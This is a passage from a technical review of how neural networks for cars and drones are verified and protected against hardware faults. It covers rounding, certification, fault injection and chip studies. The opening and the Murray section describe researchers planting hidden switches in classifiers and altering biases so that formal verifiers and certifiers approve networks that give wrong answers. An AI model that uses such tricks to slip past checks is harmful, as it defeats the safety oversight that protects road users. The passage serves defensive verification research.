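To test whether existing verifiers do this, the researchers built networks with a hidden switch, a neuron that adds constants whose sum depends on rounding. One such neuron computes ω + 1 − ω, where ω is 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. Other neurons use this result to switch the network between normal and wrong answers. The researchers added the switch to a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network then classified 98.11% of the test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

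Three more switches depend on the order of additions. The hardest one to detect adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω. Added from left to right, these numbers sum to 512. If ω comes first, the computer rounds away each 1 as it adds it, and the sum is 0. Szász and colleagues ran these networks in eight settings, one for each combination of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of 1 or 10 images. They then ran eight verifiers on all the networks.

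| Switch | Where it caused wrong answers | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number precision | At whichever precision it targets | All eight |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 5 of 8 settings | None |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 settings | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 settings | All eight |

The score even depended on the batch size. With the PyTorch library on a GPU, the network with the easiest switch scored 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time. A tester who uses batches to save time could approve a network that fails in a car, where images arrive one by one.

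According to Szász and colleagues, the four verifiers that detected the harder switch did so by luck, because nothing in their methods guarantees it. They prove that range propagation is sound in practice if it uses the same fixed order of additions, precision and rounding as the chip. If the chip may add in any order, a tool that assumes one order can compute a range that excludes a result the chip could produce. Sorting the numbers by size first does not solve this, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable in general.

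Such switches are unlikely to arise by accident, and the hardest one never caused a wrong answer in any tested setting. But a proof should rule out rare cases too. Szász and colleagues propose no fix, though their theorem suggests that an accelerator with a fixed, documented order of additions is much easier to verify than a GPU whose order varies between runs.

### Adding rounding to the proof

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, supplies the missing premise for one family of proofs. These use a number L, the Lipschitz constant, chosen so that moving the input by a distance d changes the lead by at most L × d. An image is then robust if

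lead > L × ε

The check takes milliseconds per image because L has to be computed only once. L is usually larger than the network's actual sensitivity, so this safety margin might absorb rounding errors. Murray tested this on an existing certifier that calculates with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. A certificate is false if the certifier declares an image robust but the network, run in 32-bit arithmetic, gives some image within ε of it a different class.

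For three networks that nobody had tampered with, false certificates existed only for ε between roughly 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The search found none among the test images at the usual values of ε, which are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photos). An ε of 0.3 corresponds to changing each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by about 1% of full brightness.

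Murray then acted as a malicious supplier, adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracting the matching amount in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and since biases do not affect L, the certifier treats the network as unchanged. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so a value of 0.30 becomes 0.3125, and the additions in the output layer produce further rounding errors.

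The altered network classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier declared 9,549 of the 10,000 images robust, but for 24 of them the search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. On similarly altered networks, the search refuted 204 certificates for Fashion MNIST (2.5% of those issued) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The search was not exhaustive, so more of the certificates may be false.

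A larger L would not help. Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount even if two inputs are almost identical, so no L is valid for the rounded network. Murray keeps L for the exact network and subtracts two rounding terms:

computed lead − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at the original image, and E₂ bounds it at every image within ε. Both are necessary because L applies only to exact leads. The argument uses E₁ to get from the computed lead to the exact lead at the original image, L to get from there to the exact lead at the neighbour, and E₂ to get back to the computed lead at the neighbour.

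The certifier obtains these terms by following the error through the network. After layer k, the error is at most

Dₖ = αₖDₖ₋₁ + βₖ

where αₖ is the most by which the layer can magnify the incoming error and βₖ limits the new rounding error. The certifier also checks that no number can grow too large for the format. With a lead of 1.0, an L of 2, an ε of 0.3 and rounding terms that add up to 0.05, 0.35 is left over and the image is robust. For the altered networks, the rounding terms are so large that the new certifier approves no image at all.

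On the original networks, the extra terms reduce the share of images that the certifier can approve:

| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding terms included | Rounding terms tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and measured how far the 32-bit values were off, which allows tighter bounds than a pure worst-case calculation. The loss for CIFAR-10 is high because its images have more and larger input values relative to ε, which makes the rounding terms large compared with the change that the certifier has to rule out. The size of the network has little to do with it, since a network of the same design for handwritten characters lost only 1.16 percentage points.

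The CIFAR-10 results also show that a certifiably robust classification can be wrong. Assuming exact arithmetic, 46.12% of the images were certifiably robust, but only 35.95% were both robust and correctly classified, so about one image in ten was certified as robust but misclassified.

In 16-bit arithmetic, the method approves nothing. Each operation can be off by one part in 2,048, so the worst-case error in a sum of 2,048 products is about as large as the products combined. Accelerators often add 16-bit products in a 32-bit register, which reduces the error, but Murray leaves this case to future work. Murray proved the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

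These results are fairly reassuring for an honest developer who runs an ordinary network in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray could find no false certificates caused by rounding at the usual ε, and accounting for rounding in the proof adds little computation for some networks. The results don't offer the same reassurance for 8-bit chips, because Rane's 8-bit conversion changed about 4% of decisions, far more than 32-bit rounding does. A proof about the original network is therefore weak evidence for the converted one.

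A carmaker that buys a network from a supplier it does not trust is in a worse position. Testing on the final chip, with the final settings, would expose a precision switch immediately, because accuracy would collapse, but it would miss Murray's altered networks, which are accurate on that chip too. The buyer needs its own proof that accounts for rounding and covers the delivered weights and the arithmetic the chip will use. Murray's bound on the error of a sum holds for any order of additions, so it should also prevent false proofs for the order-dependent switches, although Murray tested it on different networks.

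### Proofs about integer networks

A proof can describe the deployed network exactly if the chip computes with integers. In fixed-point arithmetic, a number with b bits represents n/2ᶠ, where n is a whole number from −2ᵇ⁻¹ to 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1 and f is the number of bits after the point. Integer sums are exact unless they overflow, so errors can come only from overflow and from rescaling, where rounding to the nearest value is off by at most half a step. Once designers specify how the chip handles both, the deployed network is a single function with a finite number of inputs. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practical soundness because its rounding error can be bounded. However, the specification has to match the chip, since processors can differ, as Shin's did when they gave different results for the same 8-bit file.

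If the three-neuron network stores its numbers in sixteenths, each input has only four possible values in the region, 8/16 to 11/16 for x₁ and 5/16 to 8/16 for x₂. Trying all 16 combinations proves that y is never below 2/16 for the integer version.

An image has far too many possible variations to check one by one. If 1,000 pixels can each stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible images, a number with 478 digits. Bit-level verification therefore turns the network into a logical formula. Each bit becomes a true-or-false variable, and each addition and multiplication becomes a set of logical rules, much like the gates in an adder circuit. The tool adds the condition that the output is wrong, and a solver searches for values that satisfy the whole formula. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds for the exact integer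 arithmetic.

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete for quantized networks with a given number format. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method finds one, or rules one out, in a reasonable time for every network. Verification with exact real-number arithmetic is also NP-complete, so by this measure quantization makes verification neither easier nor harder.

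Henzinger and colleagues showed in 2021 that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. Alsmann and colleagues trace this to two features of the problem studied there. The required property can refer to individual bits, and the bit width is a separate input, written as an ordinary number. A seven-digit number can specify arithmetic with a million bits, which makes the problem far larger than its description. This difficulty does not arise for a chip with fixed 8-bit arithmetic.

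The two problems can differ in practical difficulty even though they belong to the same complexity class. With real numbers, once a tool has fixed which neurons are active, the remaining problem is a linear programme, which solvers handle efficiently. An integer network also rounds at every rescaling, so its remaining problem is not linear.

Most of these proofs assume that the hardware has no physical faults. One exception is *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025), which examines whether 4- and 8-bit networks remain robust when up to four bits flip. The researchers used MNIST classifiers and networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. They retrained the 45 ACAS Xu networks because the bound-propagation method DeepPoly could prove few of the safety properties on the originals.

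### Proofs about program code

Some small networks run as ordinary C code on a processor. A software verifier can examine that code, which fixes the number format and the order of operations, and can reveal errors that real-number proofs miss. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in their neurons. In exact arithmetic, it never falls as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

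Manino and colleagues gave eight software verifiers 912 problems with known answers and up to 15 minutes of processor time for each. On average, the tools solved 11% correctly, answered 3% incorrectly and reached no verdict on the rest. CBMC solved the most, 371, but also gave 121 wrong answers, all of them reports of violations that do not exist. ESBMC solved 162 and gave no wrong answers. False alarms waste time, but PeSCo gave ten false "safe" verdicts, which are dangerous.

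The tools did best on single layers, where they solved 42% of the problems on average. Of the 296 problems about control networks, including one for aircraft formation flying, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. Progress since then has been uneven. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 of the 912 problems but gave ten wrong answers, while the 2026 version gave no wrong answers but solved only 114.

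### Proofs about the accelerator's circuits

On an accelerator, the circuits do most of the arithmetic, so a proof about the program is not enough. Engineers describe a circuit at the register-transfer level (RTL), specifying how the stored bits change at each clock tick. *NeuroAbs* (2026) explains that a property-checking tool either proves that this description satisfies a property or returns a sequence of steps that violates it. The main obstacle is the size of modern circuits.

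One difficulty is that many accelerators lack a precise definition of what their instructions do. *TensorLift* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extracts such a definition automatically from the circuit description. For one multiplier unit of Gemmini, an open-source accelerator, the software first produced 686 lines of bit-level operations, then reduced them to 49. The core of the shorter version is a familiar formula that multiplies two lists of numbers, adds the products to a running total and limits the result to the allowed range.

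Gao and colleagues proved that the core arithmetic and data transfers in the extracted definitions match the circuit-derived model, for both Gemmini and a second open accelerator, VTA. They checked the remaining operations only against simulator results. The extraction also revealed hardware functions that a handwritten definition of Gemmini had left out.

Someone also has to show that the compiler gives the accelerator the right commands. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) presents Bolt, a tool that does this for individual operations. Bolt compares the operation in the compiler with a formal model of what the hardware does when it receives the commands. A user first rearranges the loops in the compiler's version to match those in the hardware and describes where each number is stored in the chip's memory.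 A solver then proves that both versions produce the same output.

Bolt proved four of six operations correct at the real hardware's parameters within a six-hour limit. These were three kinds of pooling, which condenses neighbouring values into one, and a convolution that adds to earlier results. The basic convolution and the linear layer, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, timed out, and Bolt could verify them only for scaled-down versions of the hardware. The largest linear layer it proved had 32 inputs and 32 outputs and took about five hours; the real configuration had 64 of each.

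In principle, proofs like these could connect a robustness result for the integer network to the compiler's commands, and connect those commands to the circuit description. But Gaonkar et al. and Gao et al. worked on different accelerators, all open-source research designs. The manufacturer of a commercial vehicle chip would have to do the proofs itself or disclose its circuits.

### How large a network each method can handle

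Carmakers rarely publish the size of their networks. For comparison, ResNet-50, the image classifier from the conversion tests, has about 26 million weights, and networks that drive a car from raw camera images can be much larger. The methods differ widely in how close they come to this size:

| Method | Arithmetic covered | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation with case splitting | Exact real numbers, in most tools | Competition networks from about 100 parameters to 138 million, not necessarily solved |
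| Lipschitz check | Exact real numbers | Billions of parameters |
| Lipschitz check with Murray's rounding terms | 32-bit floating point | At least 4.2 million weights |
| Bit-flip verification | 4- and 8-bit integers | Small networks, such as ACAS Xu with about 13,000 parameters |
| Software verification | The C program's exact arithmetic | Problems with up to 170,000 parameters, most of them unsolved |
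| Verification of accelerator commands | A formal model of the hardware | One operation at a time |

The number of parameters is only part of what makes a network hard to verify. The competition's traffic-sign networks have up to 1.7 million parameters. Its two vision transformers, a type of network common in recent vision systems, have fewer than 80,000 because the team that submitted them kept them small, knowing that transformers are hard to verify. They classify only about 60% of their test images correctly. Software verifiers have yet to solve most problems on networks far smaller than ResNet-50, which has about 150 times as many weights as the largest network in Manino and colleagues' collection.

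Small control networks are a more realistic target for formal proof than camera networks. Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, so engineers can state a safety property for an entire range of encounters. Nobody has a formula that defines which images contain a pedestrian, so for camera networks engineers have to settle for proofs about small variations of individual photos.

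## What hardware faults do to a network's output

Nearly all the tests and proofs described so far assume that the chip works properly. A random hardware fault makes that assumption false in one vehicle at one moment. Its effect can range from nothing to a collision, depending on which bit changes, how long it stays wrong and what the vehicle is doing.

### Where faults come from

Cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere and produce showers of neutrons. When a neutron strikes an atom in a chip, the fragments release electric charge, and enough charge in the wrong place flips a stored bit. Alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging can cause these soft errors in the same way. A particle can also hit a logic gate and cause a brief voltage glitch. The glitch does harm only if it reaches a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit between clock ticks, just as the flip-flop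 takes in a new value.

Neutrons are more frequent at higher altitudes because there is less air above to absorb them. Denver, at 1,600 metres, receives roughly four times as many as a city at sea level, and an airliner at cruising altitude receives several hundred times as many. A delivery drone at 120 metres receives only about 10% more than a car on the road below. Altitude therefore makes little difference for small drones but a great deal for large ones that fly as high as airliners.

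A chip's own activity can also cause faults. When thousands of multipliers start at once, the supply voltage may dip for a few billionths of a second. During this dip, called a voltage droop, the logic slows down, and a flip-flop may store an old value because the new one arrives too late. A droop doesn't damage the chip, but it can recur whenever the chip runs the same demanding layer.

Particle strikes and voltage droops cause transient faults. These are called transient because their cause is brief, but the wrong value can last much longer. Permanent faults come from manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, or from ageing, as transistors slow down and metal wires erode. A permanent fault typically leaves a wire stuck at 0 or 1, which corrupts every calculation that passes through it.

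### Following one flipped bit

In an 8-bit signed integer, the leftmost bit counts as −128, so a 5 becomes −123 if that bit flips.

A bit flip can change a floating-point number far more. A 32-bit number stores an exponent E in 8 bits, and its value is proportional to 2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷. For 0.5, E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the leftmost bit of the exponent flips, E becomes 254 and the number becomes 2¹²⁷.

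| Stored number | Bit that flips | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5, as an 8-bit integer | Lowest | 4 |
| 5, as an 8-bit integer | Highest | −123 |
| 0.5, in 32-bit floating point | Lowest | 0.50000006 |
| 0.5, in 32-bit floating point | Sign | −0.5 |
| 0.5, in 32-bit floating point | Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 0.5, in 16-bit floating point | Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

The effect of a fault depends on the chip. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design that multiplies 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights and adds the products in a 32-bit register. The chip then divides the sum by a power of two, rounds it, clips it to the range from −128 to 127 and applies the activation function.

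Suppose the correct sum is 3,000, which the chip divides by 64 and rounds to 47. One of the weights is 5, and its input is 20. If a bit flip changes the weight to −123, the sum falls by 2,560 to 440, and the output is 7 instead of 47.

If the flip hits the sum, the effect depends on which bit changes. Losing a bit worth 8 leaves 2,992, which still scales and rounds to 47, so the error disappears. Gaining a bit worth 2³⁰ makes the sum larger than a billion, but clipping limits the output to 127. If the sign bit flips, the output clips to −128, which becomes 0 if the activation function zeroes negative numbers.

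Later layers can mask the remaining errors. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, so it discards a wrong 7 next to a correct 30 but would pass on a wrong 127. The next layer mixes any surviving error with hundreds of correct values, and the final label changes only if the error that reaches the output exceeds the top class's lead.

Reusing a weight spreads a fault to more outputs. A convolutional layer applies each weight at every position, so a bit flip in a weight in main memory affects all 40,000 outputs of a channel on a 200-by-200 map. If the flip hits a temporary copy next to a multiplier, it affects only the outputs that the chip computes before overwriting that copy. *Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a faulty copy is used in four calculations and corrupts four outputs.

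*API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN Accelerators* (Omland, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a chip that multiplies two 16-by-16 matrices in blocks of 4 by 4. A flipped value in the small cache beside one multiplier array makes at most eight of the 256 results wrong, in at most two of the 16 result blocks. The same flip in main memory before the multiplication would make 16 results wrong. Nobody can work out the number of wrong results from the network file alone, because it depends on the order in which the chip does its work.

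### How researchers inject faults

Random faults occur too rarely in any one chip to study by waiting for them. Researchers instead cause faults deliberately, a method called fault injection, and compare the network's output with that of a fault-free run.

| Method | What researchers disturb | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software injection | A weight or intermediate value in the network program | Leaves out the chip's schedule and control circuits |
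| Circuit simulation | Any flip-flop at any clock tick | Very slow, and needs the chip's design files |
| Emulation | Signals in the circuit description, running on a large hardware emulator | Needs the design files and costly equipment |
| Configuration injection | Configuration bits of a real FPGA | Fault rates do not carry over to ASICs |
| Beam test | A whole chip in a particle beam | Expensive, and shows little of what happens inside |

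Circuit simulation works on the chip's register-transfer description and is the most precise pre-manufacture method. *Thales* reports that it is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than running the network in software. In *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms*, Nabil, Saied and colleagues ran an accelerator's circuits on an emulator sold by their employer, Siemens, and the rest of the computer as software. They report a thousandfold speed-up over simulation.

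Software injection is the easiest method, but it can mislead. *ENFOR-SA* (2026) points out that high-level methods leave out control signals and the registers between processing steps. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) used electromagnetic pulses to disturb a finished accelerator. It notes that simulations of the network cannot reproduce a flip in a program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction.

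Software tools also usually treat every weight as equally likely to be hit by a fault. According to *Thales*, values in slow layers stay in the chip longer, and the chance of a hit can differ between layers by a factor of 100. When the tests included realistic probabilities and control faults, the networks lost far more accuracy than the usual tools estimated. The researchers checked their probabilities against more than 2.6 billion circuit-level fault injections.

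*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports tests that exposed two generations of GPU to neutron beams, simulating more than 380,000 years of normal operation. A 10-FIT device would fail about 33 times in that period, enough for a rough estimate of its failure rate. The researchers then compared the beam results with simulated faults to find which simulated faults affect the output in a similar way. They extended an injection tool for NVIDIA GPUs so that it could simulate faults that corrupt several parallel threads as well as faults that corrupt a single bit.

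A beam test measures how often a chip fails, including failures that nobody thought to simulate. Simulation can trace a failure to a particular register, information a designer needs before deciding what to protect.

### Do neural networks tolerate faults by nature?

Many researchers used to think that neural networks tolerate hardware faults, but the argument for this is plausible only if the error is small and temporary, affects data rather than the circuits that direct the data, and occurs in a network whose output is a label. A layer adds up hundreds of products, so one wrong product should hardly matter. Rounding, clipping and activation functions remove part of the error, and the label stays the same unless the remaining error exceeds the top class's lead.

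*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a 2025 retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues on their influential 2017 study, collects results from later work. For most of the networks listed, between 0.09% and 1.6% of injected transient faults changed the output. The experiments used different fault models and number formats, so their results cannot be used to rank the networks.

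A chip can be unsafe even if each fault is unlikely to change its output, because many faults may occur. If a chip's unprotected flip-flops suffered 10,000 upsets per billion hours and 0.3% of them changed the output, the chip would produce 30 wrong outputs per billion hours, or 30 FIT. That is three times the 10 FIT that Li and colleagues take as the limit for a whole chip at ASIL D. They found in 2017 that the accelerators of the time had higher failure rates than safety standards suggested.

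**Number format.** Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit fixed-point formats, one with 21 bits before the point and one with 5. The format with the larger range had a 260 times higher rate of silent data corruption. Flipping the top bit before the point changes a value by about a million in that format, but by only 16 in the other. Floating-point numbers behave similarly. In one image classifier, 1.62% of faults changed the output with 32-bit numbers and 0.28% with 16-bit numbers. Choosing a format with just enough range for the network therefore protects it with little overhead.

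In floating-point networks, bit flips in the high exponent bits caused most of the wrong labels, while flips in the sign and fraction bits rarely changed the label. A flip from 0 to 1 was worse than one from 1 to 0 because it makes the number larger.

In the 8-bit accelerator of Jonckers and colleagues, the 32-bit accumulators were the most vulnerable to bit flips. A flip in an accumulator changed the label in up to about 25% of cases for a three-layer digit classifier and up to 30% for a small network that classifies colour photos. Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed the label. An accumulator can hold much larger errors, and it is exposed for longer because it adds up many products before passing on the sum.

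The figure also depends on the network. On the same digits, it was about 2.5% for a convolutional network called LeNet. The version of LeNet for colour photos classified only 70.8% of them correctly even without faults, compared with 98.6% for the digits. Jonckers and colleagues suspect that its narrow leads, rather than the photos, made it so sensitive to faults. All three networks are far smaller than those used in cars, so the percentages are unlikely to apply there.

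Studies disagree about which layers are most vulnerable to faults. Li and colleagues found that faults in later layers were more dangerous in two networks, whose normalization layers shrink large errors that arise earlier. A third network, which has no such layers, showed little difference. Rahman, Laskar and Li, in *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network*, find the first and last layers most vulnerable. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) summarises recent work as showing that vulnerability differs markedly between layers and number formats. A designer who wants to protect only some layers therefore has to test the specific network on the chip that will run it.

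**Control logic.** Some flip-flops hold addresses, counters or settings instead of weights and pixels. Later layers can't average out an error in these, because the chip may fetch the wrong data or stop altogether. *Thales* notes that faults in the central control circuits usually crash the accelerator. Such crashes are at least easy to notice. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026), a study of an accelerator in the Belle II particle-physics experiment, cites earlier work in which faults mostly made designs with much control logic time out, while designs that process data as a continuous stream mostly produced a single wrong output.

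A permanent fault in a multiplier corrupts every layer that uses it, for every image the network processes. Omland and colleagues explain that the effect is hard to predict because it depends on which part of the network the chip assigns to the damaged array. A single matrix multiplication split into four blocks of work can be assigned to 16 arrays in 43,680 ways.

Nabil and colleagues forced faults onto signals in NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design, and kept them there while it classified images with the network ResNet-18. One fault reduced accuracy by about 10%, and 32 simultaneous faults reduced it by 95%. A safety tool had picked the signals because they were critical, so a random defect would probably do less harm on average. Thirty-two independent faults at once are also very unlikely, although damage to a whole region of the chip might look similar.

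Hardware faults tend to produce different wrong labels from a network's ordinary mistakes. A network that misclassifies a bus will often label it as another vehicle, and the car still brakes, but a fault that flips a high-order bit can make the network label the bus as an albatross. Rahman and colleagues sorted object classes into groups and counted how often a mistake crossed from one group to another in a way that could affect safety. Mistakes caused by hardware faults were up to four times as likely to do so as ordinary mistakes. A car's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much harm its hardware faults can do.

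Neural networks tolerate most single transient faults in their data, especially when they use narrow number formats and the top-scoring output is well ahead of the next. They do not reliably tolerate permanent damage or faults in control circuits. A safety case must include measurements of fault tolerance on the chip in question.

### A full study of one commercial chip

The Ethos-U55 is a small accelerator that Arm licenses to chipmakers for products such as wearables, cameras and medical devices. In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) tested whether the accelerator could meet ASIL D. They had access to its circuit description.

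The study simulated four versions of the chip, with 32, 64, 128 and 256 multipliers, running two image classifiers, CifarNet and ResNet-18, and a speech recogniser called Wav2Letter. For each application, it injected more than 2 million faults, each flipping the bit in one flip-flop at one clock tick, and ran the inference to the end. An injection counted as silent data corruption if it changed the top label or, for speech, the accuracy of the transcription. With this many injections, the margin of error is below 1% at 99% confidence.

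The researchers then needed a limit to compare the results with. They assumed that all the electronics on a self-driving car's main chip may fail at a combined rate of 10 FIT under ASIL D, and gave the accelerator a share in proportion to its area. For the smallest version, this share is 0.12:

10 FIT × 0.12 = 1.2 FIT

One inference takes 0.3 milliseconds. A billion hours are 3.6 × 10¹² seconds, enough for 1.2 × 10¹⁶ inferences in a row. The accelerator may therefore corrupt

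1.2 / (1.2 × 10¹⁶) = 10⁻¹⁶ of its inferences

or one in 10 million billion. Tyagi and colleagues print the budget as 0.12 FIT instead of 1.2, which would allow only 10⁻¹⁷. Since they go on to use 10⁻¹⁶, the printed figure appears to be a slip that does not affect their result. For a million cars that each drive one hour a day, 1.2 FIT means one corrupted inference about every 830 days.

The 12% area share is a bigger weakness. The researchers take Tesla's driving chip as their reference but do not show how they derived the figure, which seems high for an accelerator designed for small embedded devices. If the true share were 1.2%, the limit would be ten times stricter.

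All four versions missed the ASIL D limit, although they met the limit of 100 FIT per chip that the study uses for ASIL B and C. CifarNet was the least affected by faults and Wav2Letter the most. The contribution of each block had little to do with its size:

| Block | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Traversal unit | Directs data to and from the multipliers in the right order | Most vulnerable block |
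| Weight decoder | Reads the weights and hands them to the multipliers | Among the most vulnerable |
| Memory transfer unit | Moves data between external memory and the chip | Twice the area of the weight decoder but similar vulnerability, because it is often idle |
| Multiplier array | Multiplies and adds | Vulnerability changes with the number of multipliers |
| Activation unit | Adds the bias and applies the activation function | About as large as the traversal unit but far less vulnerable, because the function masks many errors |
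| Clock and power unit | Supplies the clock signal | No silent errors, only crashes |

The traditional remedy is to build everything twice and compare the results, which adds at least 100% to the accelerator's area. Replacing every flip-flop with a hardened type that is less likely to flip would add about 60% but narrowly miss the limit. The researchers met the limit by combining the two methods. In the smaller versions, they duplicated only the traversal unit and the weight decoder and used hardened flip-flops in the other blocks. The largest version needed duplicates of every block except its configuration registers.

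The abstract gives the extra area as 38%, while the results section gives 53% as the lowest figure for chips with 16-nanometre transistors. Either is clearly less than full duplication would need. Adding 15% extra area brought the error rate down to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, but the last reduction, to 10⁻¹⁶, took roughly another 30%.

Several assumptions may make the chip look more reliable than it would be in a car. The fault rates cover only alpha particles, not cosmic neutrons, and the researchers did not count crashes. They also assumed that all memory has its own protection and that duplication catches every error. The blocks' error rates were on average 3.3 times lower with 7-nanometre transistors than with 16-nanometre ones. But the ranking of the blocks changed with the application, so protection designed for one network may be inadequate for another.

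Later studies support selective protection but differ on where to apply it. Jonckers and colleagues would protect the accumulators first, whereas the Ethos study identifies the traversal unit and the weight decoder as the parts to protect. The findings probably differ mainly because Jonckers and colleagues injected faults only into the registers that data passes through, not into the control circuits.

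### Upsets in FPGA configuration memory

In many FPGAs, a soft error can act like a permanent fault. The chip normally writes its configuration memory only at start-up, so a flipped bit there leaves the circuit wrong for every image until the bit is rewritten. Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025), in *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, note that such upsets are orders of magnitude more common than physical damage.

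Researchers tested the DPU, AMD's standard neural accelerator for its FPGAs. AMD does not disclose the circuit, so they first worked out which part of the configuration memory it occupies. They then flipped one random bit at a time, loaded the altered circuit onto a real board and classified 500 images. They repeated this for 5,000 bits and 14 networks, at about ten seconds per fault.

Flipping configuration bits changed nothing in 86.07% of cases, mainly because many of these bits do not control any active logic. Another 0.28% of cases changed only the scores. In 5.92% the network misclassified up to a tenth of the images, in 6.61% it misclassified more than a tenth, and in 1.12% the device stopped responding. Flips that affected the wiring were the most likely to cause heavy damage. The pattern was much the same for all 14 networks, which makes sense if the damage is in a circuit they all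 use.

For comparison, the researchers injected faults into the weights and intermediate values of the same networks in software:

| Location of the fault | No effect at all | At least one image misclassified | Misclassification among faults with any effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA configuration | 86.1% | 12.5% | 90% |
| Weight | 0.1% | 49.7% | 50% |
| Intermediate value | 22.8% | 19.2% | 25% |

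Buccellato and colleagues' conclusion that software tests underestimate the effect of faults holds only for faults that have some effect. Per injected fault, a flipped weight was about four times as likely to cause a misclassification as a flipped configuration bit. The comparison is also uneven because the software networks used 32-bit floating-point numbers, where a single flip can change a value enormously, while the DPU used 8-bit integers. To work out the risk for a vehicle, engineers would also need to know how often each memory suffers an upset, which fault injection does not measure.

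The study shows that testing only the weights would miss faults in the circuits. An altered circuit can misread every image in the same way, and reloading the weights would not repair it.

### From wrong outputs to wrong driving

A corrupted output endangers people only if the vehicle acts on it for long enough and at the wrong moment. Suppose a fault makes a car accelerate sideways at 1 metre per second squared. If the fault corrupts a single camera frame, the error lasts a thirtieth of a second and moves the car sideways by less than a millimetre, and the next output can correct its course. If a corrupted weight causes the same error for two seconds, the car moves 2 metres, far enough to enter the next lane.

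Whether a wrong output causes an accident also depends on the traffic and the rest of the driving system. Misjudging the distance to the car ahead may do no harm if that car is far away. Other sensors may contradict the network, the planning software may reject an impossible path, and in a driver-assistance system a human may take over. To measure these effects, researchers have to inject faults into a complete driving system and simulate how the car responds.

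Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *AVFI*, were among the first to inject faults into a simulated car, targeting its sensors, neural networks and hardware. In the same year, an overlapping group developed DriveFI, which selects promising faults rather than random ones. It does this with a Bayesian model, which calculates probabilities from known cause-and-effect relationships. *FaultGene* (2026) describes tests that flip bits in the registers of a CPU and a GPU while these processors drive a simulated car.

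In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues compared two systems in the driving simulator CARLA. Learning by Cheating is a research system that drives without human help by predicting five points on the car's path. OpenPilot is a driver-assistance product that works with more than 250 car models. In each run, the researchers flipped two bits in one 32-bit weight before the car set off and left the weight corrupted throughout.

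The experiments flip two bits because error-correcting memory can repair a single flip but can only detect a double one. They also assume that the car carries on after a double flip is detected, which is pessimistic for a well-designed system.

Learning by Cheating has about 21 million weights, and there are 496 ways to flip two bits in each. That makes more than 10 billion possible faults, far too many to test. Besides choosing weights at random, the researchers therefore ranked them by importance:

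importance = (gradient × weight)²

The gradient measures how much the network's error changes when the weight changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the weight estimates how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero. A hazard in these runs meant following another car too closely or leaving the lane by more than a set distance.

| Fault | Learning by Cheating: accidents | OpenPilot: hazards | OpenPilot: accidents |
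|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random weight | 5.9% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| One of the 500 most important weights | 12% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| One of the 50 most important weights | 14% | 22.7% | 0.5% |

Every hazard in Learning by Cheating led to an accident, because the system has no safety checks. In one run, only one of the system's five path points was wrong, but the car followed a curve through all five, turned too wide and hit a wall.

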